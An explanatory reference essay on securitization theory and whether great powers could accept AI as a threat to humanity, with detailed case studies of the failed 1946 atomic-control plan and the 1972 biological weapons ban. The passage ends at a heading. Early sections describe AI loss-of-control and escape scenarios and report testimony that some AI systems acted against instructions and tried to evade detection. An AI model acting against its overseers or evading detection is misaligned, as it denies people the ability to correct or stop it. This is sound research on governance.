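# Could AI be accepted by states as a threat to humanity, and what would that take?

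## What it means for states to treat a danger as a threat to humanity

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilization. For a long time mostly researchers discussed this risk, but the people who build AI now discuss it in front of governments. On September 23, 2026, executives from three of the leading AI companies briefed the UN Security Council. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the briefing came amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. The powers on the Council disagreed about what should happen next.

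Even if the warning that AI threatens humanity is right, it is far from obvious that any government would act on it. A state can listen to the warning, repeat it in a speech and carry on as before. Whether the great powers, above all the United States and China, could come to accept it as grounds for exceptional joint measures is a political question, and scholars of international relations have a theory for questions of this kind.

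*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) dates the concept of existential risk to the early twenty-first century and to work such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. Applied to AI, the concept covers several routes to disaster. The one that worries many AI researchers most is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The concern is roughly that developers train a system without being able to check exactly which goals it has learned, then give it more and more work, including building its successors. If its goals differ from theirs and it is more capable than the people overseeing it, their attempts to correct it may fail. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the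 Council that some systems had already acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He also named catastrophic misuse and concentration of power as dangers. A government may fear a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen without believing that AI could escape human control, and it would then want different measures from a government that feared loss of control.

### Securitization theory

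Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They started from the observation that people decide which dangers are matters of security and which are matters of ordinary policy. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, an online essay on AI and national security, gives a toy example. If a country builds a coal plant near its border and the smoke kills ten people a year on the other side, nobody would expect the neighbor to bomb the plant. If the same country fires a missile that kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a real option, even though fewer people died.

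A securitizing actor, usually someone with standing, declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object, which is whatever the actor wants to protect, such as a nation, a faith or a species. The actor also asks for exceptional measures that would break the usual rules and that promise a way out of the danger. The declaration and the request together make a securitizing move. The move becomes securitization only if the audience, the people whose agreement the actor needs, accepts it. Measures that would previously have caused outrage then become possible. Deogin's examples include confining whole populations to their homes during the Covid-19 pandemic and detaining terrorism suspects without trial.

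The theory draws on an idea from the philosophy of language, that some sentences do things as well as describe them. An introduction to the theory in E-International Relations quotes the 1998 book's comparison with betting, making a promise and naming a ship. Calling something a matter of survival is also an act of this kind. When it works, the speaker gains permission to spend without the usual debate, keep secrets or suspend a law. But a leader who has said the nation's survival depends on an issue cannot easily drop it. Partly for that reason, the theory's founders never recommended securitization as a routine. They generally preferred desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of emergency handling and back into ordinary politics.

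On September 7, 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Here Türk is the securitizing actor and humanity is the referent object. His audience is the countries that host AI development or are part of its supply chain, because he called on them to agree on red lines, limits that the technology must never cross. Whether red lines count as an exceptional measure depends on where states draw them. They would if they forced a government to abandon a military program during a rivalry, but not if they only banned things no government wants to do.

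Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde named three conditions that make it easier to get something accepted as a security threat. The claim should follow the familiar plot of security talk, with a threat to survival, a point of no return and a possible escape. The speaker should hold a position of authority. The threat should also resemble things that people already find threatening, such as tanks on a border. Warnings about AI fit the plot well. The speakers' authority is less clear, because company heads know the technology better than nearly anyone but also sell it, so a listener can take the same warning as expert testimony or as advertising. The warnings do badly on the third condition, because a misbehaving computer program doesn't look like anything that has ever killed a large number of people. A salient event, meaning a sudden and visible incident that draws public and official attention to a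 danger, might partly make up for this.

The political scientist Thierry Balzacq has pressed hardest on what the 1998 version left open. He argues that words alone do little. Securitization succeeds when an actor uses analogies, images, emotions and policy tools, as well as declarations, to convince a particular audience in a particular context that something vital is exposed and that a policy must follow at once. The same speech can therefore succeed in one year and fail in another. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reviews the research that grew out of this correction, much of which concerns a gap in the original theory. Buzan and his colleagues had said that an issue becomes securitized only when the audience accepts it as such, but they said very little about who the audience is or how anyone could tell that it has accepted. Their test was that the argument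 should "gain enough resonance" to make it possible to legitimize emergency measures, but nobody can measure resonance. One scholar proposed looking for a change in policy instead. But policies change by degrees, so it is still hard to say how much change would show that the audience has accepted.

There can also be more than one audience. The review cites work by Mark Salter, who separates popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations. It recommends that researchers look for the "enabling audience", the one that empowers someone to act. In Paul Roe's study of Britain in 2003, that audience was Parliament. Tony Blair failed to win moral support from the public for invading Iraq, but he won formal support from Parliament, and Britain went to war. No parliament can vote on behalf of the whole world. Public alarm and scientific consensus may put pressure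 on governments, but the enabling audience for a global measure on AI is the few governments whose refusal would make it fail.

### Claims made on behalf of humanity

Most securitization concerns one state and its enemies. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) recall the older explanation that states can easily cast each other as threats, while it is hard to find an audience for a claim about the entire international system. They then argue that securitization happens above the level of the single state more than their school had noticed, and they call this macrosecuritization. The referent object is larger than a state, and when the claim is accepted, many smaller security issues are grouped under it and ranked below it. During the Cold War, a land dispute in Southeast Asia or a strike in Latin America could be treated as part of one worldwide struggle.

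As that example suggests, something "larger than a state" need not be all of humanity. Buzan and Wæver proposed four cases: the Cold War, the movement against nuclear weapons, climate change, and the global war on terror. They also distinguished the kinds of universal claim behind such cases. Some actors defend an ideology they think would be best for everyone, such as liberalism or communism. Some claim superior rights for one group, as the Nazis did. Others defend the existing international order, such as state sovereignty against terrorist networks. Still others warn of a physical threat, such as nuclear war or climate change, and only they treat the survival of humanity itself as the thing to protect.

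The Cold War was probably the most successful macrosecuritization of the twentieth century, if success means that audiences believed it and governments acted on it. Governments responded by building enough nuclear weapons to endanger everybody, so acting to protect a very large referent object does not necessarily make humanity safer. In the rest of this discussion, "macrosecuritization" means the kind that has humanity as its referent object, unless the text says otherwise.

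Governments can respond in several ways to a claim that a danger threatens humanity. They can accept it, or use it for their own purposes. After September 2001, for example, Beijing began to present unrest in Xinjiang, which it had earlier called separatism, as part of the worldwide terrorist threat. Governments can also treat the issue as ordinary policy, with targets and conferences but no emergency, or try to remove it from the agenda. Most states have laws that give officials extra powers once a national emergency is declared, but an international declaration of a climate emergency gives no one extra powers.

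AI already attracts a mixture of these responses. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of twenty-five speech acts by government agencies, technical organizations and the media, finds two ways of talking about AI. In the first, speakers name concrete adversaries and justify extraordinary measures. In the second, they treat AI as a set of risks for regulators to reduce with their usual tools. The analysis also finds a tension between speakers who want to protect a nation and speakers who want to protect humanity. Twenty-five texts are too few to show which of these is prevailing, but they do show that the word "risk" in an official speech is weak evidence of a securitizing move.

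### Sears and the great powers

The fullest attempt to explain why claims on behalf of humanity so often fail comes from Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023. In 2020 he proposed a policy framework called existential security. He argued that humans face a growing number of threats of their own making, which could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to extinction. In his view, "human security" has serious limits as a guide to such threats, and "national security" can make them worse because its standard tools are armed force and the balance of power. Existential security would instead take humankind as its referent object. Hobson and Corry count the proposal among the first efforts to think systematically about how security relates to existential risk, though their subtitle, "Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?", suggests a moral worry about it.

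In his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, which scholars usually cite as Sears 2023, Sears examined why states have not adopted existential security if the case for it is so strong. He calls the problem macrosecuritization failure. It occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue frames it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do not respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger and ensure the security of humankind" (quoted in Deogin).

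Sears starts from the fact that no world body has both the authority to speak for humanity and the means to protect it. A national leader who securitizes an issue at home can call on an army and a treasury, whereas a UN Secretary-General has to ask states for help. The great powers therefore collectively decide whether a claim that something threatens humanity succeeds, because they are its main audience and would have to carry out the measures. In a separate paper, Sears defined a great power by its capacity to destroy humanity. He checked eight leading states against nuclear war, climate change and AI, and concluded that China, Russia and the United States qualify.

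Inside each great power, two security narratives then compete for the ear of the leadership. In the humanity narrative the danger itself is the enemy, and the remedy is mutual restraint, which may include limits on sovereignty. In national securitization the referent object is one state, the enemy is usually a named rival, and the remedy is to get ahead of that rival or deter it. Sears thought three things decide which of them prevails:

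- how stable the distribution of power between the leading states is;
- how much power and what interests the domestic actors have who press each narrative on the government;
- what political leaders believe about the threats they face.

The powers can agree and act when these factors favor presenting the danger as a threat to humanity. If the factors favor presenting it as a national threat instead, each side fears the other more than the common danger, and the attempt to have it treated as a threat to humanity fails.

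Deogin, who draws on Sears throughout, argues that a government cannot hold both narratives at once. Their referent objects, humanity and the state, compete for priority whenever their interests diverge. With a dangerous technology this happens almost immediately, because the safest course for everyone may be to stop while the safest course for one state may be to hurry. Secrecy then prevents the open discussion that might have revealed a shared interest. A government that believes its survival depends on supremacy will race even against a rival that is not racing, and the rival will soon notice.

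Deogin applies this to *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay on superintelligence by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of its seven uses of "existential", Deogin counts one that unambiguously refers to the risk AI poses to humanity and three that refer to an "existential race" with China. Word counts are a crude measure, and Deogin wrote as an opponent, but the counts show how one might sort a text into one narrative or the other by looking at what the author wants to protect, and from whom.

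Sears studied three cases in depth: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and artificial intelligence from 2014 onward. According to Deogin, he also considered seven others: nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. Deogin reports four of the ten as successes or semi-successes (biological weapons, non-proliferation, the ozone hole and nuclear winter) and atomic energy as a promising start that ended in failure. On AI, Sears concluded that states had mostly securitized it as a technology of national supremacy. That conclusion is now old, since he defended the dissertation in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023), the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

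### How much the theory can bear

The central variable, consensus among the great powers, is hard to separate from the outcome it is meant to explain. In Sears's account, failure occurs when the great powers do not agree that an existential threat to humanity exists, that it demands extraordinary measures and that it takes precedence over other concerns. But powers that sincerely agreed on all three points would already be close to acting. If a researcher infers the consensus from the treaty and then uses it to explain the treaty, the explanation is circular. To avoid this, a researcher would have to measure agreement before the outcome and from other evidence, such as private deliberations or statements a government made before it knew what the deal would require it to give up. The three background conditions are more useful here than consensus, because a historian can establish how stable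 the balance of power was, or what a president believed, without knowing the outcome.

The small number of cases is a more serious limit. With three conditions and three detailed cases, some story about the conditions will fit almost any pattern of results. The list of ten cases helps less than its length suggests, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. The ten therefore cover about six distinct dangers, and cases about the same danger share much of their history. Rivalry also varies too little to explain why one attempt failed and others partly succeeded. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals when atomic control failed, and they were still rivals when they backed the non-proliferation treaty and the ban on biological weapons. Sears can plausibly reply that their rivalry was stable in the late 1960s but not in 1945. It is also plausible that governments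 agree when they have to give up little. Industry could find substitutes for the chemicals that destroy ozone, and a state with a nuclear arsenal gives up less when it renounces biological weapons.

The two narratives may not exclude each other. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) treats them as often intertwined, because a state does not survive a catastrophe that ends civilization. On this view, existential security succeeds only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. If Sears is right, advocates of joint action on AI should avoid the language of national security. If Lewis-Jones is right, defense ministries will agree to joint action only when it is framed in that language, and advocates would need to persuade each ministry that uncontrolled AI, whether a rival's or its own, would endanger its country. The cases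 should offer evidence on this, since we can ask which reasons governments gave in private for each agreement.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears by considering timing. According to the author's summary, posted online as *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, people disagree about whether a new technology threatens humanity, so there is no consensus to act on. By the time the threat is common knowledge, armies, alliances and habits have formed around the technology, and removing it is very difficult. This happened with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence may also make major wars rarer while making the eventual one far worse. In any given year the chance of catastrophe looks small, so each generation finds it reasonable to leave the problem to the next. Surveys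 partly support this, since many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not list it among their country's biggest problems.

The author thinks the same could "possibly" be true of AI, where each further step may bring profit and add only a modest risk. The nuclear record is awkward for Sears's theory because it shows that broad recognition of a threat to humanity can last for decades without the measures it would seem to require.

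### An explanation from time

Yevgeny Uchaev and Artem Kvartalnov, of MGIMO University in Moscow, think the problem goes deeper than rivalry. Their paper *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) begins with the point that every claim of existential threat implies that the threatened object might come to an end. To say that nuclear weapons threaten humanity is to say that humanity's time may be finite. They argue that modern politics assumes the opposite, a future without a fixed end, and that the system of sovereign states depends on this assumption. They may have in mind that states borrow over generations, swear perpetual alliances and postpone their quarrels, none of which makes much sense if there may be no later date.

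In their account, this has two effects. People who consistently press the claim end up attacking the state system, as advocates of world government did after 1945, and governments resist. Policymakers who work inside the system are tempted to "eternalize" the threat, reinterpreting it as something humanity can live with indefinitely, through deterrence in the nuclear case or gradual management in the case of the climate. The evidence for both effects comes from the debates on atomic energy in the 1940s and on climate cooperation between 1987 and 1992. In an earlier article on nuclear weapons, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) describe this as a contradiction with no stable outcome. If the sense that time is finite spreads, it leads toward hierarchy above the states, but if the sense that time is indefinite persists, it hides the severity of the danger and makes nuclear war more likely.

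The climate case separates the two theories. Between 1987 and 1992 the rivalry between Washington and Moscow eased, then ended with the collapse of the Soviet Union. If rivalry were the main obstacle, those years offered about the best possible conditions for agreement, yet the result was a framework convention without binding cuts in emissions. That fits eternalizing rather well. It also fits the fact that fossil fuels were cheap and reducing their use was expensive, an explanation the argument from time doesn't rule out.

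Uchaev and Kvartalnov's choice of cases has the opposite weakness to Sears's. They hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or the climate has ever succeeded, so they look only at failures, and failures alone cannot show whether ideas about time made the difference. The 1987 ozone agreement would be a useful test, because states acted on a global danger without surrendering sovereignty. Perhaps they could do so because few people had described the ozone hole as the possible end of mankind. If so, states might be least able to act on warnings about AI in their most extreme form, and a government that answers talk of extinction with a proposal for technical standards may be eternalizing the problem even while it cooperates in good faith.

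In Deogin's summary of Sears, nuclear non-proliferation is a semi-success, but for Uchaev and Kvartalnov nothing about nuclear weapons has succeeded. Much of this difference comes from how each account defines acceptance.

### Three levels of acceptance

This reference uses its own scale to assess every case. The scale divides acceptance into three levels because governments often reach one level and go no further.

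Acknowledgement in words means that a government says, in its own name, that the danger threatens humanity. A joint statement by leaders can do this even if it is not binding. Warnings from scientists or company heads do not count, nor does a communiqué about "opportunities and challenges" or a government statement that mentions only a threat to its own nation.

Commitment to measures means that the government agrees to specific limits on its own conduct, as well as its rivals', that it would ordinarily refuse, such as giving up a weapon, halting a line of development, or letting in foreign inspectors. A treaty is the clearest form, and a public renunciation by one state can also qualify, but an agreement to hold further talks does not.

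Compliance means the government does what it promised, and keeps doing it when that becomes harder or nobody can see. This level is the hardest to judge, and the evidence sometimes takes decades to come out.

A state does not have to reach the levels in order. It can give up a weapon because its generals have no use for it, without ever mentioning humanity. It has then made a commitment without acknowledging a threat to humanity, and the commitment should not be attributed to the securitizing move. Compliance does not prove that the danger has shrunk, because states can fully comply with a weak commitment. Sears's standard, a response sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger, is therefore stricter than all three levels together.

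## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy, 1945–1946

Scientists began asking governments to put atomic weapons under international control before anyone knew whether such weapons would work. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who knew about the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build the bomb, met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Bohr wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and open talks on controlling it, because he believed an arms race would otherwise follow. He had no details to offer on inspection or on what would happen to existing weapons. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

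In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the US government's senior science advisers, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that other countries could catch up in atomic weapons within four years and that too much secrecy could itself start a race. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory and named after its chair, the physicist James Franck, argued that dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would reduce the chances of a later agreement, because other countries would hardly trust a government that had built such a weapon in secret and then used it. The report proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9.

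Officials began serious work on international control only after Hiroshima, the salient event of this case. By the end of 1945, scientists from the Manhattan Project had formed a movement to press for control, with its own organizations and a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They had new prestige and could point to a destroyed city. But they spent much of their effort correcting the mistaken popular belief that the bomb depended on a single "atomic secret" that America could keep. In 1946, a fight in Congress over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American program took still more of their time. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, the scientists gave that fight far more thought than they gave the plans for international control.

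Governments moved fast at first. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada called for a UN commission on atomic energy, and in December the Soviet Union agreed. On January 24, 1946, the UN General Assembly created the commission by 47 votes to none in the United Nations' first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission*. The Assembly told the commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons "from national armaments" and protecting states that complied from those that cheated. The commission was to work in stages, each building enough confidence for the next. At Soviet insistence, it answered on security matters to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto.

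### The American plans and the Soviet reply

The State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare an American position, and the committee gave the technical work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power authority, led the consultants, who included Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Their work appeared in March 1946 as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

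Most of the steps that produce fuel for a reactor also produce material for a bomb. A country with a civilian program is therefore always part of the way to a weapon, and inspectors in its plants would have to judge what the operators intended. The consultants thought inspection alone would not be enough, so they proposed to take the dangerous work away from states. A UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and run the world's uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, and every plant that made material usable in a bomb. States could keep research and power reactors under license, with fuel that the Authority had "denatured" by mixing in another form of the metal to make it unsuitable for weapons. If anyone else ran a dangerous plant, its existence would prove the violation. The Authority would also spread its own plants over several countries so that, if the system collapsed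 and governments seized the plants on their soil, no single country would gain a large advantage.

The United States would keep making bombs until the Authority existed and would then transfer its material and plants in phases. The consultants conceded, in a passage reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, that this would end the American monopoly sooner, but they thought it would end anyway. They did not say whether the existing bombs would be destroyed or go to the UN, and they put too much faith in denaturing, which other scientists soon criticized as impractical. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, they deliberately left out punishments to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

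President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. In his speech of June 14, 1946, which appears in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority's control over dangerous plants but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. His main addition was punishment for states that broke the agreement, with no veto to protect them. He reasoned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving little time for debate.

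The order of steps in Baruch's plan suited the United States. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, with free access for its staff. Control would then pass to the Authority in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole system, including punishments, was in operation. The Soviet Union would thus have to give up its secrecy well before the United States gave up its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could withdraw partway through, having gained the Soviet information and lost little.

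Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. His draft treaty, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported it at the time, would have outlawed atomic weapons first. The parties would destroy their stocks within three months, though only the United States had any, and pass laws to punish violations within six. Plants would not be internationally owned, and a committee would work out later how to check compliance. Gromyko wanted the veto kept "in any circumstances". At the end of July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he added that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection. The veto would have let the Soviet Union block any sanctions against itself.

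The two sides argued about the veto for months, though it probably mattered less than either claimed. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they chose, including by declaring war, whatever the Security Council did.

At the end of December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members approved a report based largely on the American proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union was expected to veto it, and the Council sent the question back to the Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, follows the talks through two more reports. In the last, in May 1948, the Commission admitted that the talks had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the General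 Assembly suspended the Commission's work that November.

### Why it failed

Sears's theory that each power comes to fear the other more than the common danger fits the American record from early 1946 quite well. In February and March the public learned of a Soviet atomic spy ring, the diplomat George Kennan sent Washington his long telegram arguing against cooperation with Moscow, and the Soviet Union missed a deadline for leaving Iran. By the middle of the year Truman had lost interest in atomic control. Even Oppenheimer had given up by 1947, when he asked the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. But fear of a rival did not lead everyone to the same conclusion. Stimson had wanted to make cooperation conditional on political reform inside the Soviet Union. By September 1945 he thought reform unlikely and the bomb more dangerous, and he urged a direct agreement instead.

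Rivalry of this kind explains the Soviet side less well, because Stalin ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, before the worst of these quarrels. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses documents from Stalin's personal papers to show how he handled the talks. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that it looked as if Moscow opposed any verification. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. Holloway thinks this was more likely an attempt to deny the Americans a political advantage while the Soviet program went ahead than a real softening. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. A recollection from so long afterward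 is weak evidence alone, but the order of August 1945 is consistent with it.

The exposure of Soviet espionage reduced American support for the plan, although historians disagree about how much it changed policy. The espionage also presumably gave Stalin less reason to bargain for knowledge that his agents were already collecting.

Wallace blamed the order of the plan's steps. He said the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits, and Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. A fairer order was conceivable, since the State Department had drafted a plan in December 1945 in which later stages could begin before earlier ones were complete. But Gromyko objected to the plan's end result as well as the order of its steps. He called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable"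 and said that the proposed inspection could not be reconciled with the sovereignty of states. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have told the Americans enough about Soviet activities without looking to Moscow like a threat to the Soviet state. If they are right, changing the order would not have been enough. The Commission's majority answered in 1948 that nations would have to share some of their sovereignty. Its answer supports Uchaev and Kvartalnov's argument that people who press the case that something threatens humanity consistently end up in conflict with the state system.

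Many American officials who backed international control did so only as long as they had to give up little. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. He believed that the United States and its allies could corner the world's uranium, but he treated that effort as a state secret, so hardly anyone could question his estimate. The Soviets took four years, as Bush and Conant had warned. The United States had also come to rely on the bomb in place of soldiers. Wu notes that the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946. Secrecy was so tight that in January 1946 one group of war planners assumed they had 196 bombs, when the country had about seven.

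Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several of these causes would each have been enough on its own to make the plan fail. That seems right, at least for Stalin's decision and for American unwillingness to disarm first. These two causes are also hard to separate. Washington never offered to give up its bombs early, so Stalin never had to refuse such an offer, and his work on a Soviet bomb meant that Washington never had to show it would keep its side of a bargain.

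On the scale of acceptance, both governments at least partly reached acknowledgement in words. Baruch, the US representative, told the Commission that it had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". The Soviet statements were weaker. A New Zealand government paper in the National Library of New Zealand records the Soviet delegate praising the January resolution as a "noble move", and Gromyko's draft would have made any violation a "crime against humanity", but such a crime need not threaten humanity's survival. By the second half of 1946, however, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda.

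Neither government committed to limiting itself. The January resolution was an agreement to talk, and each side offered to limit itself only on terms the other would not accept, so there was nothing to comply with. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

People who write about controlling AI often return to this episode. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy usually object that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Hatz replies that even when two technologies have little in common, a precedent can still serve as a warning or show that governments once took radical ideas seriously.

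The problem of who moves first arises whenever one power leads, whatever the technology. An agreement requires the leader to give up its lead and the follower to accept inspection, and each would like the other to start. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work that Hatz reviews, conclude that no rival will regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. AI may make the problem harder to solve. Once a state can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which a state would have enough AI.

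There was less unity after Hiroshima than several of the works Hatz reviews imply when they contrast that period with today's disagreement about the risks of AI. Churchill thought the bomb would let Britain and America dominate world affairs, and Stalin does not seem to have feared it much. Hiroshima showed governments that the bomb was terrible but also useful in war. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would instead show that its owner could not rely on it. Governments might then hold back more than they did in 1946, or each might decide that its own engineers would be more careful. Without such an event, people who warn about AI are in roughly the position Bohr was in in 1944, predicting a danger that has not yet caused visible harm.

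The two cases differ more sharply in ownership. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants, so it could have handed them over. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and a government that promised to transfer or halt it would first have to make them comply. This is possible, since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put fissionable material under government ownership, which Wu calls an unprecedented intrusion into private enterprise. But the atomic industry hardly existed then, while companies already sell AI across the economy. A government-run "Manhattan Project" for AI, which some Americans have proposed, would make the two cases more alike.

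The planners of 1946 also had a physical material to control. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced computer chip, which comes from a small number of suppliers. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarizes, think governments could use chips to control AI much as they use uranium to control bombs, but they see two weaknesses in the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. And a trained model, unlike a bomb, is a file of numbers, called weights, so anyone who steals it can run as many copies as their chips allow. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, is more hopeful. He argues that checking an AI treaty need be no harder than checking some nuclear treaties has been, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and engineers develop the methods in advance.

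The 1946 record gives some reason for caution about chips. Groves wrongly thought his side could corner the uranium, and the consultants hoped for too much from denaturing. Chips have no denatured form, since a company can use the same ones to design a medicine or train a dangerous model. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post on what the episode means for AI, suggests aiming for partial, targeted enforcement rather than a world monopoly. Governments lowered their aims for atomic energy in a similar way in 1957, when they set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body than the one Lilienthal's consultants had designed. By then the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb.

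## The ban on biological weapons, 1969–1972

The rivals who failed to agree about atomic energy later banned a whole class of weapons. On April 10, 1972, during the Cold War, governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention, promising not to develop, make or keep germs and toxins as weapons. Sears counted the convention as a success or close to one. The American side is unusually well documented because the US government has declassified the minutes and option papers behind President Richard Nixon's decision to give these weapons up. Readers can therefore compare the reasons officials gave each other in private with the reasons Nixon gave the public.

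### From a petition to a treaty

Biological weapons spread disease using bacteria, viruses or the poisons that living things produce. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the first use of biological and chemical weapons in war but let states make and store them. In the 1960s the United States had still not ratified it. The American military kept small stocks of agents for use against people and crops, and its plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days.

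President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers told him in a memo that they could think of no situation where biological weapons would have significant military value (reprinted in Mauroni 2014, *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of declassified documents). They also warned that large-scale use might leave a lasting source of infection or even, in theory, produce a new form of a disease that nobody could treat. They wanted Johnson to promise publicly that the United States would never use biological weapons first.

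In February 1967 more than 5,000 scientists and physicians, including 127 members of the National Academy of Sciences, sent the White House a petition asking for the same promise on chemical and biological weapons. They also asked for a policy review and an end to the use of tear gas and crop-killing herbicides in Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected that a public promise would take options away from the president. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara then advised Johnson against making a statement.

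In March 1968, the Army tested the nerve agent VX in the open air at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and thousands of sheep died in a nearby valley. The incident, the most prominent in this case, embarrassed the Army and drew attention to its testing. But VX is a chemical weapon, so the incident alone doesn't explain why Nixon gave up biological weapons and kept chemical ones.

Nixon ordered a review of the chemical and biological weapons programs in 1969, the first in more than fifteen years. He discussed the results with the National Security Council on November 18, and opened by calling the matter "a difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". A week later he announced that the United States would renounce every form of biological warfare, arrange to dispose of its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. On chemical weapons he promised only that the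 United States would not use them first.

Nixon also endorsed the aims of a British draft treaty. Britain had proposed at the disarmament talks in Geneva that governments deal with biological weapons before chemical weapons, according to a history by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The proposal required little sacrifice from Britain, which had already given up its own biological program, as Leitenberg points out in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

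The Soviet Union opposed separate treaties for biological and chemical weapons, and many non-aligned countries also preferred a single treaty. On March 30, 1971, the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. Nobody has fully explained the change. Press reports collected by CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, linked it to the Communist Party Congress that opened in Moscow that day with disarmament on its agenda. According to a declassified U.S. State Department memo, the Soviet ambassador, Aleksei Roshchin, had earlier hinted that Moscow could change its position once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol. If ratification was a condition, Moscow dropped it, since the United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975.

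The two powers submitted identical texts on August 5, 1971. According to Time, the American ambassador, James Leonard, told reporters that these were "real disarmament measures", unlike earlier agreements that had only prevented new kinds of arming. Tuzmukhamedov, a professor of international law, records that the UN General Assembly approved the treaty that December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, and that it came into force in March 1975.

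### Why the United States gave the weapons up

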